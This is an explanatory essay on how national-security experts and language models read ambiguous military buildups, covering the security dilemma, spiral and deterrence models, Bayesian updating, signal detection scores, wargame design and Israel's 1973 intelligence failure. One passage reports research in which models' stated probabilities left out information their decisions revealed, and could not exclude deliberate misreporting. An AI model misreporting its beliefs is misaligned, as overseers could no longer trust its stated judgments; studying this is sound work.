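# How human experts and language models read ambiguous military buildups in the same crisis scenarios

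## Why the same military preparations can be read in opposite ways

A military buildup is ambiguous when the available evidence fits both an offensive and a defensive purpose. The government across the border has to decide what the preparations are for, usually before the evidence becomes clearer. Researchers have begun to present such crises to national-security professionals and to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare their responses.

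In an invented case, two countries, Kestria and Dolen, share a border and distrust each other. Over two weeks, Kestria moves four brigades, perhaps 16,000 soldiers, to within 40 kilometres of the border. It sets up two field hospitals stocked with blood behind the brigades. Its defence ministry announces a ten-day exercise.

Kestria could be preparing to invade. The brigades would go in first, the hospitals would treat the wounded, and the exercise would give Kestria an excuse for moving everything into place. But if Kestria expected Dolen to attack, it would also send brigades to the border, where the attack would come, and it would need hospitals for the same reason. It might announce an exercise to show Dolen that its army was ready. If Kestria only wanted to train its army, it would do all of this too, because medics also need practice. And if it was bluffing to win a concession, it would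 make its preparations look as much like those for an invasion as it could.

Observers read Russia's military preparations in different ways before it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In January, *Russia moves more troops westward amid Ukraine tensions* (Isachenkov, 2022) reported that Russia was sending troops from its far east to Belarus for joint drills, while Western governments feared an invasion of Ukraine. Later that month, three US officials quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say* (2022) described the blood as a key indicator of military readiness. One official cautioned Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance of CNN that moving blood was not an absolute indicator of an invasion. Ukraine's defence ministry suggested that the story might be Russian psychological warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about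 Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*.

The alarming interpretation was right, but the blood supplies alone could not have shown that. The officials who spoke to Reuters said that such indicators help to determine whether Moscow would be prepared to invade if Vladimir Putin decided to. Most of what satellites and spies can count is evidence of readiness rather than of the decision itself. The same limit applies in the CIA's *Watchman for All Seasons*, which teaches warning analysis with a made-up country. The analyst adds up the indicators and gets a rough idea of how ready that country is to attack. *Watchman* acknowledges that in practice the signals may be partial, ambiguous or missing, and that an attack with missiles alone would need so little preparation that there might be almost nothing to see.

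Intelligence officers call the middle of this range ambiguous warning. The defence analyst Regan Copple, interviewed for Decisive Point's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, explains it as knowing that something is coming without knowing quite what or when. Her example is a mass mobilisation with an unknown destination. More experience does not necessarily bring agreement. Her article of the same name describes officers with strong and divergent views on what would count as a clear signal of war.

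### The security dilemma

Even if Kestria is acting only out of fear, its military preparations can make Dolen less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows threaten nobody, but Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

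The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not notice it. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's objections as a sign of guilt. Jervis quotes US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told senators in 1949 that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. By that logic, a Soviet protest could only be evidence of Soviet guilt. Kestria's generals could interpret a complaint from Dolen about the exercise in the same way.

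Kestria's government also cannot solve the problem by being honest about its intentions. It cannot guarantee that it or its successors will keep them, and the brigades will still be there if those intentions change.

Jervis argues that how much this matters depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Once a buildup is under way, what matters most is whether the side that strikes first does better than the side that waits. If it does, waiting for clearer evidence is dangerous for Dolen. Kestria can work this out, so it has a reason to attack before Dolen does, even if it never wanted a war. Jervis adds that where offence dominates and wars are frequent, leaders become quick to see aggression in ambiguous evidence. If defence has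 the advantage, for example because of mountains or good fortifications, Dolen can man its positions and watch without threatening anyone.

Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914, most European decision-makers thought that offence had a large advantage and that whoever moved first would benefit. Once the war had started, trenches and machine guns showed that they were wrong.

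The other variable is whether an offensive posture looks different from a defensive one. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga doubted that it could, saying a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, answered that some cases were clear even if no exact line could be drawn. Jervis mostly sides with Simon, and his best test is mobility. Tanks can occupy another country's territory and forts can't, although tanks can also cut off an invader's advance.

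Apparently defensive equipment can still serve an attack. Anti-aircraft weapons can only hit planes that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences over the battlefield. In 1936 the German Foreign Minister expected Central European countries to change their foreign policies once they saw that new forts on Germany's western border kept France out of German territory. By the mobility test, Dolen could take some comfort if Kestria were building concrete fortifications. Dolen can infer much less about Kestria's intentions from four brigades that can drive across the border, and almost nothing from the hospitals.

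Jervis crossed the two variables to get four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can react slowly and with restraint |
| **The postures look different** | No dilemma, but attack may pay; offensive deployments give warning | Doubly stable |

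He thought that the top right cell came closest to describing most of history and that Europe before the First World War resembled the top left. Kestria and Dolen belong somewhere in the top row, but readers can't tell from the briefing which cell. Two competent readers could therefore disagree about the buildup simply because they make different assumptions about who would win.

Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a state such as Kestria can reveal peaceful motives without endangering itself only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Where defence is strong, every state buys defensive forces anyway, so buying them reveals little, and a state has to make a large concession to convince others.

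### Two models, two expensive mistakes

Dolen now has to respond. It could mobilise and make threats, or hold its forces back and offer talks. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout for a course on American foreign policy, explains how either choice can lead to war.

In the spiral model, the rival is defensive and responding firmly is a mistake. Dolen mobilises, expecting Kestria to back off. Kestria, already nervous, takes the mobilisation as confirmation of its fears and sends more brigades. Dolen concludes that its first response was too mild and mobilises further. Two states with a small quarrel can end up at war this way.

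In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and restraint is the mistake. Dolen offers a concession to calm things down. Kestria decides that its threats worked and makes new demands, backed by new threats. When Dolen finally stands firm, Kestria does not believe it and goes too far.

Which model fits depends first on whether the rival has larger aims than it admits. The handout adds that some aggressors do not think of themselves as aggressors. A state that knows it is probing for weakness will take a concession as a sign of weakness, but one that feels wronged may not, so conciliating it may be safer. It also matters how strong the rival is, whether its claims are legitimate, and whether getting what it demands would help it take more later.

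MIT OpenCourseWare describes both models as involving a misperception, but the spiral model does not strictly need one. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, which means that states seeking only security can have good reasons for actions that drive them towards conflict. A player alarmed by Kestria's brigades has therefore not necessarily reasoned badly.

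*War and Misperception*, a later article by Jervis (1988), argues that people who disagree over the two models mostly disagree about the rival's intentions. The focus is therefore on a player's reading, meaning what the player believes the preparations are for, rather than the response, meaning what the player then does or recommends. The two wrong readings that matter most here are a **false alarm**, which mistakes defensive or routine preparations for preparations to attack, and a **missed warning**, which takes preparations to attack as defensive, routine or a bluff.

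In the spiral model, a false alarm is dangerous because Dolen's reaction to a harmless exercise may start the war it feared, while in the deterrence model the danger comes from a missed warning. People who have only one model in mind tend to treat the other mistake as nearly harmless. Richard Perle, describing the views of Senator Henry Jackson, said that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because if the Soviets turned out not to be aggressive, it would lose only money. This argument leaves out how a frightened Soviet Union would react to the buildup. The British made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Their view of how the First World War had started inclined them to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and they tried to satisfy him.

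Jervis would like states to choose policies that do not fail disastrously under either model, but he admits that nobody has fully worked out how. He also notes that these errors are hard to count, because a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even once all the records are open. A minister who thought an attack 70 per cent likely is also not proved wrong if none comes.

An invented crisis can avoid part of this problem if its designer decides what Kestria intends. If the scenario leaves that intention open, no answer can be counted as a false alarm or a missed warning, and researchers can only compare the players with one another.

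### Wargames and their players

A wargame is a model of a conflict in which the players' decisions affect events, and those events affect their later decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses roughly this working definition instead of NATO's official one because NATO's left out the players' decisions. NATO's own wargaming handbook now gives priority to those decisions, along with friction from the game's mechanics and feedback.

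In a crisis game about Kestria, the players might get a briefing, a role (Dolen's national security council, say) and perhaps a list of options. They discuss the situation and choose what to do, and an umpire or a set of rules determines the consequences. The organisers then give them new information, called an inject, such as a report that the exercise has run past its closing date, and the players choose again.

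Most players in professional wargames are current or former military officers, diplomats, intelligence analysts and defence officials, often joined by some academics. The label "expert" covers both a logistics colonel and a lifelong observer of Kestria, and the two might disagree about the hospitals. The U.S. Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) describes a wargame as a tool for exploring and informing human decision-making, and reports that the college runs about seven or eight a year. Games take a lot of senior people's time and are hard to repeat, as the UK Ministry of Defence notes. With few repetitions, nobody can be sure whether a decision came from the scenario or from the particular people in the room.

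### Language models as players

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text, then repeats. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of mostly human writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

Researchers give a language model a role mainly through the text they write for it. A researcher tells the model that it is Dolen's defence minister, pastes in the briefing and the options, and asks for a choice with reasons. To simulate a whole team, the researcher can ask one model to write a discussion between several named officials, or give several copies of the model different roles and have them take turns adding to a shared transcript. In the first arrangement, a single run of the model produces every official's lines, including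 any disagreement between them.

The answers vary because the program usually picks its next word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose Dolen's minister must answer with one word, and the model gives "attack" a probability of 0.6, "exercise" 0.3 and "bluff" 0.1. Over 100 runs, the answer will be "attack" about 60 times. A setting called temperature changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as *T* approaches zero the answer is almost always "attack". Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, so a chance difference early on can affect the final choice. Rewording the briefing, reordering the options or switching to a newer version of the model can also change the answers.

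This makes repetition easy, but the results are easy to misread. If 60 of 100 runs produce the answer "attack", a direct request for the probability of an attack might still produce 85 per cent. And 100 runs of one model are closer to one person answering the same question 100 times, forgetting each answer, than to 100 experts answering it once.

### Three ways the comparison could come out

In a matched wargame, people and models get the same briefing, role and options, usually in separate runs. Models might share people's errors, since they learned from what people wrote, or they might exaggerate them. Jervis remarks that historians and political scientists are drawn to conflict more than to peaceful dealings. If the training text has the same slant, it will describe many buildups that ended in war and few that ended peacefully. This is a guess at why models might exaggerate human errors,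 and later training could instead push them towards agreeable and cautious answers. Models might also make different errors that known human biases would not predict.

Suppose researchers write two versions of the Kestria briefing with somewhat different evidence, and Kestria intends to invade in only one of them. Of 100 experts, 30 predict an attack from the harmless version (false alarms) and 20 call the hostile version harmless (missed warnings). A model that gives 30 false alarms and 20 missed warnings in 100 runs on each version, and misreads the same details, shares the experts' errors. A model with 60 false alarms and 10 missed warnings exaggerates their tendency towards alarm. A model that predicts an attack in half its runs on either version has 50 of each error, and its answers do not depend on the evidence.

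## How to tell a misreading from a cautious or aggressive choice

Suppose Dolen's national security council reads about Kestria's brigades and mobilises the army. The council may believe Kestria is about to attack. Or it may think an attack unlikely but mobilise anyway, because it could lose the country if it were wrong. An observer who sees only the mobilisation order can't tell which.

Economists face the same problem when they infer people's expectations from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, warned that the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and recommended asking people for their probabilities instead. Offering bets doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary choices reveal beliefs only if people value a prize equally whatever turns out to be true, as Tsakas (2021) notes in *Identification of misreported beliefs*. One of Dolen's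 ministers might refuse a generous bet on an invasion only because the winnings would be of little use in an occupied country.

A wargame that records only what players do, as the Stanford experiment in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) did, can show that models act more aggressively than experts, but not that they misread the rival. The simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) give more direct evidence of how models read the rival, because models had to forecast the opponent's next move before choosing their own, and rate their confidence as high, medium or low. But a forecast of the next move doesn't show what the model thinks the move is for. For example, Dolen could expect a fifth brigade from Kestria whether it thought Kestria was frightened or about to invade.

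### How evidence should change a reading

A reading should depend on how likely an attack seemed beforehand and on how much more often the new evidence turns up before attacks than at other times. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so that 10 per cent becomes 1 to 9:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

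The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if Kestria intends to attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if Kestria does not.

Dolen's foreign minister starts with a 10 per cent probability of attack and the army chief with 30 per cent. Both then learn that Kestria's exercise has passed its closing date and the brigades have stayed. If this happens before 60 per cent of attacks but only 10 per cent of the time when no attack follows, the report multiplies the odds of attack by six. The foreign minister's odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 per cent. The army chief's rise from 3:7 to 18:7, or 72 per cent.

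They now disagree about whether an attack is more likely than not, although both have used the report correctly. A researcher who asked for their probabilities only after they had read the report might conclude that the army chief had overreacted. To avoid this, the researcher has to ask for probabilities beforehand as well.

Evidence that fits an attack and an exercise almost equally well should barely change anyone's estimate. If field hospitals appear before 90 per cent of attacks and at 75 per cent of large exercises, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the foreign minister should raise her estimate of the chance of attack from 10 to about 12 per cent. She also shouldn't count field hospitals and blood supplies as two separate signs if one nearly always comes with the other.

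When attacks are rare, an attack can remain unlikely even after very good evidence of one. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) shows this with the example of a company that tests its staff for drugs. The test catches 95 per cent of users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, but only 2 per cent of the staff use drugs. Of 1,000 employees, 68 test positive, but only 19 of them (28 per cent) are users. Similarly, an expert who still expects a harmless exercise after an alarming report may not be complacent.

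### How costs turn a reading into an action

Dolen's council also has to weigh its possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *F* the cost of mobilising needlessly and *U* the cost of being unprepared. If Dolen waits, it can expect to lose *p* × *U*. If it mobilises, it can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *F*. Mobilising is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *U*)

If being unprepared is four times as bad as mobilising needlessly, the threshold for mobilising is an attack probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. Doctors face the same kind of choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* presents Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

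With a threshold of 20 per cent, the foreign minister at 40 per cent and the army chief at 72 per cent both vote to mobilise, even though they disagree widely about Kestria. Suppose the finance minister also puts the probability at 40 per cent but thinks a needless mobilisation would be as bad as being unprepared. His threshold is then 50 per cent, so he votes against mobilising even though he reads Kestria the same way as the foreign minister.

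The formula treats Kestria's intention as fixed, but in the spiral model, mobilising may provoke the attack. *F* then has to include the risk of starting a war, and a player who worries about spirals will demand stronger evidence before mobilising. Dolen may also be able to wait for another report. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must choose between raising the alarm and waiting to learn more, a choice that depends partly on how much time a response would need.

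Asking a language model for its probability helps only if the answer is related to what the model then does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, predicting social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the enemy. They asked each model 16 questions about each case, then tried to predict some of its answers from the others. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that all the other answers gave together.

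Smolin and Wilder also presented the same costs in three ways: as a probability threshold, as penalties for errors and as a bet. Of the three models they illustrate, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, stayed closest to the threshold that the costs implied. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the costs were presented as a bet. A researcher who saw only their actions could mistake this effect of the wording for a change in belief.

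*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers less reassuring evidence. The researchers asked models for medical probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried information about the patient that the stated probability had left out. For heart disease, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 16 per cent on average. The gaps were small for the strongest models, but the researchers warn that their tests could not rule out deliberate misreporting. Neither study tested military crises, so a wargame should check again whether a model's stated probabilities leave out information that its decisions reveal.

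### Alarmist readers and undiscriminating ones

A player's probabilities show what they believe, but not whether they can tell a hostile buildup from a harmless one. Signal detection theory, which grew out of spotting aircraft on radar, measures this ability separately from a general tendency towards alarm. McClelland proposes using it to score intelligence analysts.

Suppose a reader goes through many intelligence files, some about a Kestria that will attack and others about one that will not. A hit is a hostile file that the reader calls hostile. Sensitivity, written *d′*, and response bias, written *c*, come from the share of hostile files that are hits and the share of harmless files that are false alarms:

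*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent. A *d′* of zero means the reader can't tell the files apart, and a negative *c* means the reader leans towards calling them hostile.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
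|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Alarmist | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Undiscriminating | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The alarmist reader distinguishes the files almost as well as the balanced one but needs less evidence to call a file hostile. If half of the files are hostile, it gets 72.5 per cent of them right and the balanced reader gets 80 per cent, so the percentage correct alone would make it look less able. The undiscriminating reader raises just as many false alarms as the alarmist one, but its answers are unrelated to what is in the files. Asking it to be more cautious about calling files hostile would not help it tell them apart. A reader can also be both undiscriminating and alarmist. One that calls 90 per cent of all files hostile, whatever is in them, has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −1.28.

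The same calculation makes the earlier invented comparison between experts and models more precise. The experts, with 30 false alarms and 20 missed warnings per 100 answers to each version, have a *d′* of 1.37 and a *c* of −0.16. The model with 60 false alarms and 10 missed warnings has a *d′* of 1.03 and a *c* of −0.77. It raises the alarm much more readily than the experts and is somewhat worse at telling the versions apart.

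Real models can also have similar scores but behave in opposite ways. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on a test of when to call an outside program for help. The models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the program even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

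Researchers can still confuse a misreading with a cautious choice if they calculate these measures from actions. Suppose the table showed decisions to mobilise, and being unprepared for an attack did four times as much harm as mobilising needlessly. Over 100 hostile and 100 harmless files, the balanced player would miss 20 attacks and mobilise needlessly 20 times, for a total harm of 20 × 4 + 20 = 100. The alarmist player would miss 5 attacks and mobilise needlessly 50 times, for a total of only 5 × 4 + 50 = 70. A player with the same sensitivity who judged every probability correctly, and mobilised whenever the probability of attack was above 20 per cent, would produce almost exactly the alarmist pattern. A strongly negative *c* in players' actions is therefore not enough to show that they misread anything, and researchers have to look for misreading in the stated probabilities.

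People may also shift their bias after a deadly mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but had not treated it as hostile. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 civilians aboard. McClelland suggests that the *Stark* disaster had made commanders in the Gulf quicker to treat an aircraft as a threat. This is plausible, but two incidents are too few to tell whether the commanders' bias had changed or their sensitivity was poor.

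Some of the lean in the estimates may come from the wording of the question. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials and found that they were especially prone to false positives, tending to judge false statements true. Jeffrey Friedman's team showed this by reversing questions, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). In a Kestria experiment, half of the players could estimate the probability that Kestria is preparing to attack, and the other half the probability that it is not. If both groups averaged 60 per cent, the two averages would add up to 120 per cent, and the extra 20 points would come from the wording.

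A model can appear reluctant to act because it tends to answer "No" regardless of the question. When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions for 16 models, they found that this tendency explained most of the apparent reluctance in four of them. The other twelve remained reluctant to act.

The two formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among hostile cases as among harmless ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that the equivalent assumption failed for all three models he tested on factual questions. Raising the temperature also changed both sensitivity and bias, so researchers can't use it to adjust caution alone. They can avoid the equal-variance assumption by asking for probabilities, counting hits and false alarms at several cut-offs, such as 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and plotting one against the other. The area under the curve measures sensitivity without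 depending on a single cut-off.

### What makes a model bland

Critics who call a model bland may mean that it reacts little to evidence, that it varies little between runs or roles, or that the members of its simulated teams hardly disagree. Researchers have to measure these faults separately, because a model can have one without the others.

Bayes' rule shows how far a reader should move in response to evidence. If the foreign minister goes from 10 per cent to only 25 on a report with a likelihood ratio of six, her odds have tripled when they should have risen sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, she has moved ln 3 / ln 6, or about 61 per cent of the proper distance. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model tested moved less than it should have, although larger models followed the rule more consistently.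 In the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount at first and too little later. A model could therefore respond well to the first inject of a crisis game and underreact to the fifth.

Readers can differ both in how often they change position and in how far they move. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared the positions of people and models before and after they read other people's comments. The models changed position more often, but the people who did change tended to move further. The average change could be the same for both groups, which would hide this difference.

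Researchers measure variation between runs by giving the model the same briefing and role many times and looking at the spread of its probabilities. They measure variation between roles by comparing the averages for, say, a hawkish general and a cautious diplomat. A model that answers 40 per cent every time may just be consistent, but it is a poor guide to the range of expert opinion. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which repeated a psychology experiment with models, Claude gave a fictional person the same score of 1 for fairness in every response. Because the scores did not vary, the researchers could not run the statistical tests they had planned for those items.

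Measuring disagreement within a team requires a separate answer from each member before the discussion. Five advisers who answer 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70 per cent have the same average as five who all answer 40, but they have far more to argue about. A single model run that writes the whole discussion can't provide separate answers, so copies of the model with different roles should first answer privately, as people would.

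A model might raise its estimate from 10 to 40 per cent in response to the overdue exercise, as it should, but give the same two figures in every run, for every role and for all five advisers. It would then pass the test of evidence but fail the others.

### When a bias counts as shared or exaggerated

People and models may raise the same number of false alarms for different reasons. Researchers can test whether they share a particular bias by changing one feature of the scenario and comparing how much each group's readings shift.

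Suppose half of the players read that Kestria has "moved" four brigades to the border, and the other half read that it has "massed" them there. The numbers, dates and places stay the same. The experts' average probability of attack rises from 40 to 50 per cent, a shift of 10 points. A model's results could come out in any of these ways:

| Model's reading with "moved" | With "massed" | Shift | Compared with the experts, the bias is |
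|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | +10 | shared |
| 35% | 60% | +25 | exaggerated |
| 45% | 45% | 0 | absent |
| 50% | 40% | −10 | reversed |

For this comparison, a model's starting level matters only near the ends of the scale. A model that answers 70 per cent to both "moved" and "massed" rates the threat from Kestria higher than the experts do, but the change of word has no effect on its answer. A model that starts at 95 per cent has almost no room to rise. Comparing shifts in log-odds reduces this problem.

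A model can also be biased in the same direction as people, but less strongly. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared shifts in people's and models' ratings of headlines. Three models broadly reproduced the pattern of human shifts, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.86. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the shifts. GPT 5.2's shifts were closest in size to people's, while Gemma's were too small.

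The test works only if the researchers know how the change should affect readers' interpretations. The word "massed" should ideally have no effect. But adding the report about the overdue exercise should change interpretations a lot, so a model whose interpretation shifts further than the experts' may be avoiding their mistake rather than making a larger one.

Chance can also produce any of these results. To call a bias exaggerated, researchers need a confidence interval for the model's shift minus the experts' shift that lies entirely above zero. Finding that the model's shift is statistically significant and the experts' is not does not meet this standard. To call a bias absent, they need an interval around the model's own shift that is both narrow and close to zero. An interval from −8 to +12 points is too wide, because the model's bias could still be as large as the experts'.

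### A minimal matched design

A fairly small experiment could separate readings from responses:

1. The designers write one intelligence file about Kestria and settle on two true intentions, to invade or to finish the exercise and go home. Most of the file stays the same. A few details follow from the intention, such as whether the brigades have booked trains for the return journey.
2. A random draw gives each team of experts one version. Every team learns that half of the files describe a Kestria that will invade.
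3. Each player privately states the probability of an invasion, then repeats this after an inject. The team discusses the evidence and agrees on a probability of its own.
4. Only then do the players see their options and the costs of each mistake, and choose a response.
5. Several models, in simulated teams of the same size, go through the same steps many times.

The two versions must differ, or readers couldn't tell them apart. Dong and colleagues used a similar method in their questions, where a humidifier is a good idea in a very dry room and a bad one in a dangerously wet room. Both cases require the same knowledge, and only the situation changes the answer. With a single pair of Kestria files, though, one oddly phrased sentence could decide the result, so a larger study would need several pairs.

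Telling everyone how many files are hostile gives people and models a common starting point if they use it. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to tell AI-written texts from human ones, and checked whether they used such information by telling them in different runs that 20 or 80 per cent of the texts were AI-written. Going from 20 to 80 per cent should multiply a reader's odds that a given text is AI-written by 16. The Kestria designers could run the same check.

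Participants give their probabilities before they see the options because a list that includes a pre-emptive strike, for example, suggests that the designers have a war in mind. But stating a belief can also change what people do next, as Yamin and colleagues point out. They avoided this problem with models by asking for beliefs and actions in separate conversations. Experts will remember the beliefs they stated, so the designers could let some teams go straight to the options and check whether those teams choose differently. The models should get both versions too.

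Once five experts have talked to each other, their answers are no longer independent, so twenty teams of five count as 20 observations of a team's decision, not 100. Model answers that share the same reasoning are not independent either. Smolin and Wilder had models write some reasoning about a case and then answer several times from it. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. At that rate, 100 answers, five from each of 20 pieces of reasoning, carry about as much information as 33 independent ones.

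Researchers also learn nothing about untested models from repeated runs. Dong and colleagues tested two same-size releases of Mistral-Small-24B and found that one was too reluctant to act and the other too ready. Testing only one would have given a misleading picture of the pair.

Experts are the scarcest part of the comparison. If 20 expert teams get the hostile file and 16 recognise it as hostile, their hit rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 58 to 92 per cent. Running the models another 10,000 times would not narrow that interval.

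## How people misread buildups: historical cases and experiments

Governments have made both mistakes Dolen has to fear. In 1973, Israel saw preparations for an invasion and thought they were an exercise. Ten years later, NATO held an exercise that some Soviet officers may have mistaken for preparations to attack. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several governments watched the same troops and disagreed about why they were there.

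### Egypt's exercise in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973. Israel's director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, did not tell the army that war was coming until about 4.30 that morning, and he expected it to start at 6 p.m. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), held him and his head of research primarily responsible for the mistaken assessments.

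Israel saw the Egyptian and Syrian forces massing before the 1973 war. The Agranat Commission described the forces along the front lines as unprecedented in size, and Israel's military intelligence branch had received numerous warnings in the days before the attack. Its analysts thought the Syrian forces were defensive and the Egyptian forces were on an exercise like those of earlier years. On 5 October, their confidence had begun to slip, but they still gave war a "low probability", and even "lower than low".

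The analysts relied on two assumptions, known in Israel as "the conception". They assumed that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep into Israel and paralyse the airfields there, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. A mistake about Egypt therefore led to a mistake about Syria, because analysts who believed Egypt was only exercising also concluded that the Syrian divisions were there for defence.

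Egypt had also massed troops before without attacking. In testimony reported in The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, Zeira listed large drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, and said an officer who sees the same thing a fourth time takes it for a drill. According to testimony in The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*, the analysts had correctly called the May buildup an exercise while some senior officers disagreed, and this success made the analysts more confident in October.

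Three harmless drills are weak evidence about a fourth. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of times something has happened, adds two to the number of chances it had, and divides the first by the second. For the fourth massing this gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or a 20 per cent chance of attack. Zeira knew more about Egypt than the rule takes into account, so his estimate could reasonably have been lower, but the forces in October were larger than before, which was a reason to raise it. Dolen would mobilise at 20 per cent if being unprepared were four times as bad as mobilising needlessly.

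Better access to Egyptian officers might not have helped Israel much. Of the 281 captured officers Israel later interrogated, only 18 had known by 4 October that Egypt was going to attack, and another seven found out on 5 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. An Israeli spy who talked to the rest that week would have found that they believed they were on an exercise.

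Robert Jervis discussed the analysts' central error in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976): people interpret new evidence to fit what they already expect. Jervis did not think this was stupid, because nobody can interpret a troop movement without some prior idea of what the other side wants. People go wrong when they count evidence that fits several explanations as support for the one they already hold. The Egyptian buildup was consistent with an exercise, but it was at least as consistent with an invasion, so it should not have made the analysts more confident that it was an exercise.

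An early interpretation can also get in the way of a later one. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described an experiment on this in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Psychologists showed people blurred photographs and slowly brought the images into focus. The blurrier the first image was, the clearer it had to become before people recognised it, because they had formed an early guess and held on to it. Analysts who follow a buildup from its first days are in the same position, and a colleague who first sees the file on the last day may do better.

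Not everyone accepts that the conception caused the surprise. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces this explanation to the five members of the Agranat Commission and points out that planners need working assumptions. The objection is fair, since the analysts who got May right had assumptions too. It is weaker against the commission's more specific complaint that Zeira had further means of collecting information that might have settled the matter and chose not to use them.

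American analysts made the same mistake with less at stake. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) reports that a US review found the evidence of a coming war "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive. A report of 29 September described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front. On the day the war began, a US intelligence document still stated that an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president.

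That judgment is close to what Heuer called mirror imaging, which means filling gaps in knowledge by assuming that an adversary reasons as you do. An American general would not start a war he expected to lose. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, could lose on the battlefield and still gain if the war restored Arab prestige or made the great powers press Israel for a settlement. The analysts had considered this in their May 1973 estimate, where they wrote that if Egypt attacked, it would do so in spite of the military consequences. By October, they no longer gave the idea much weight.

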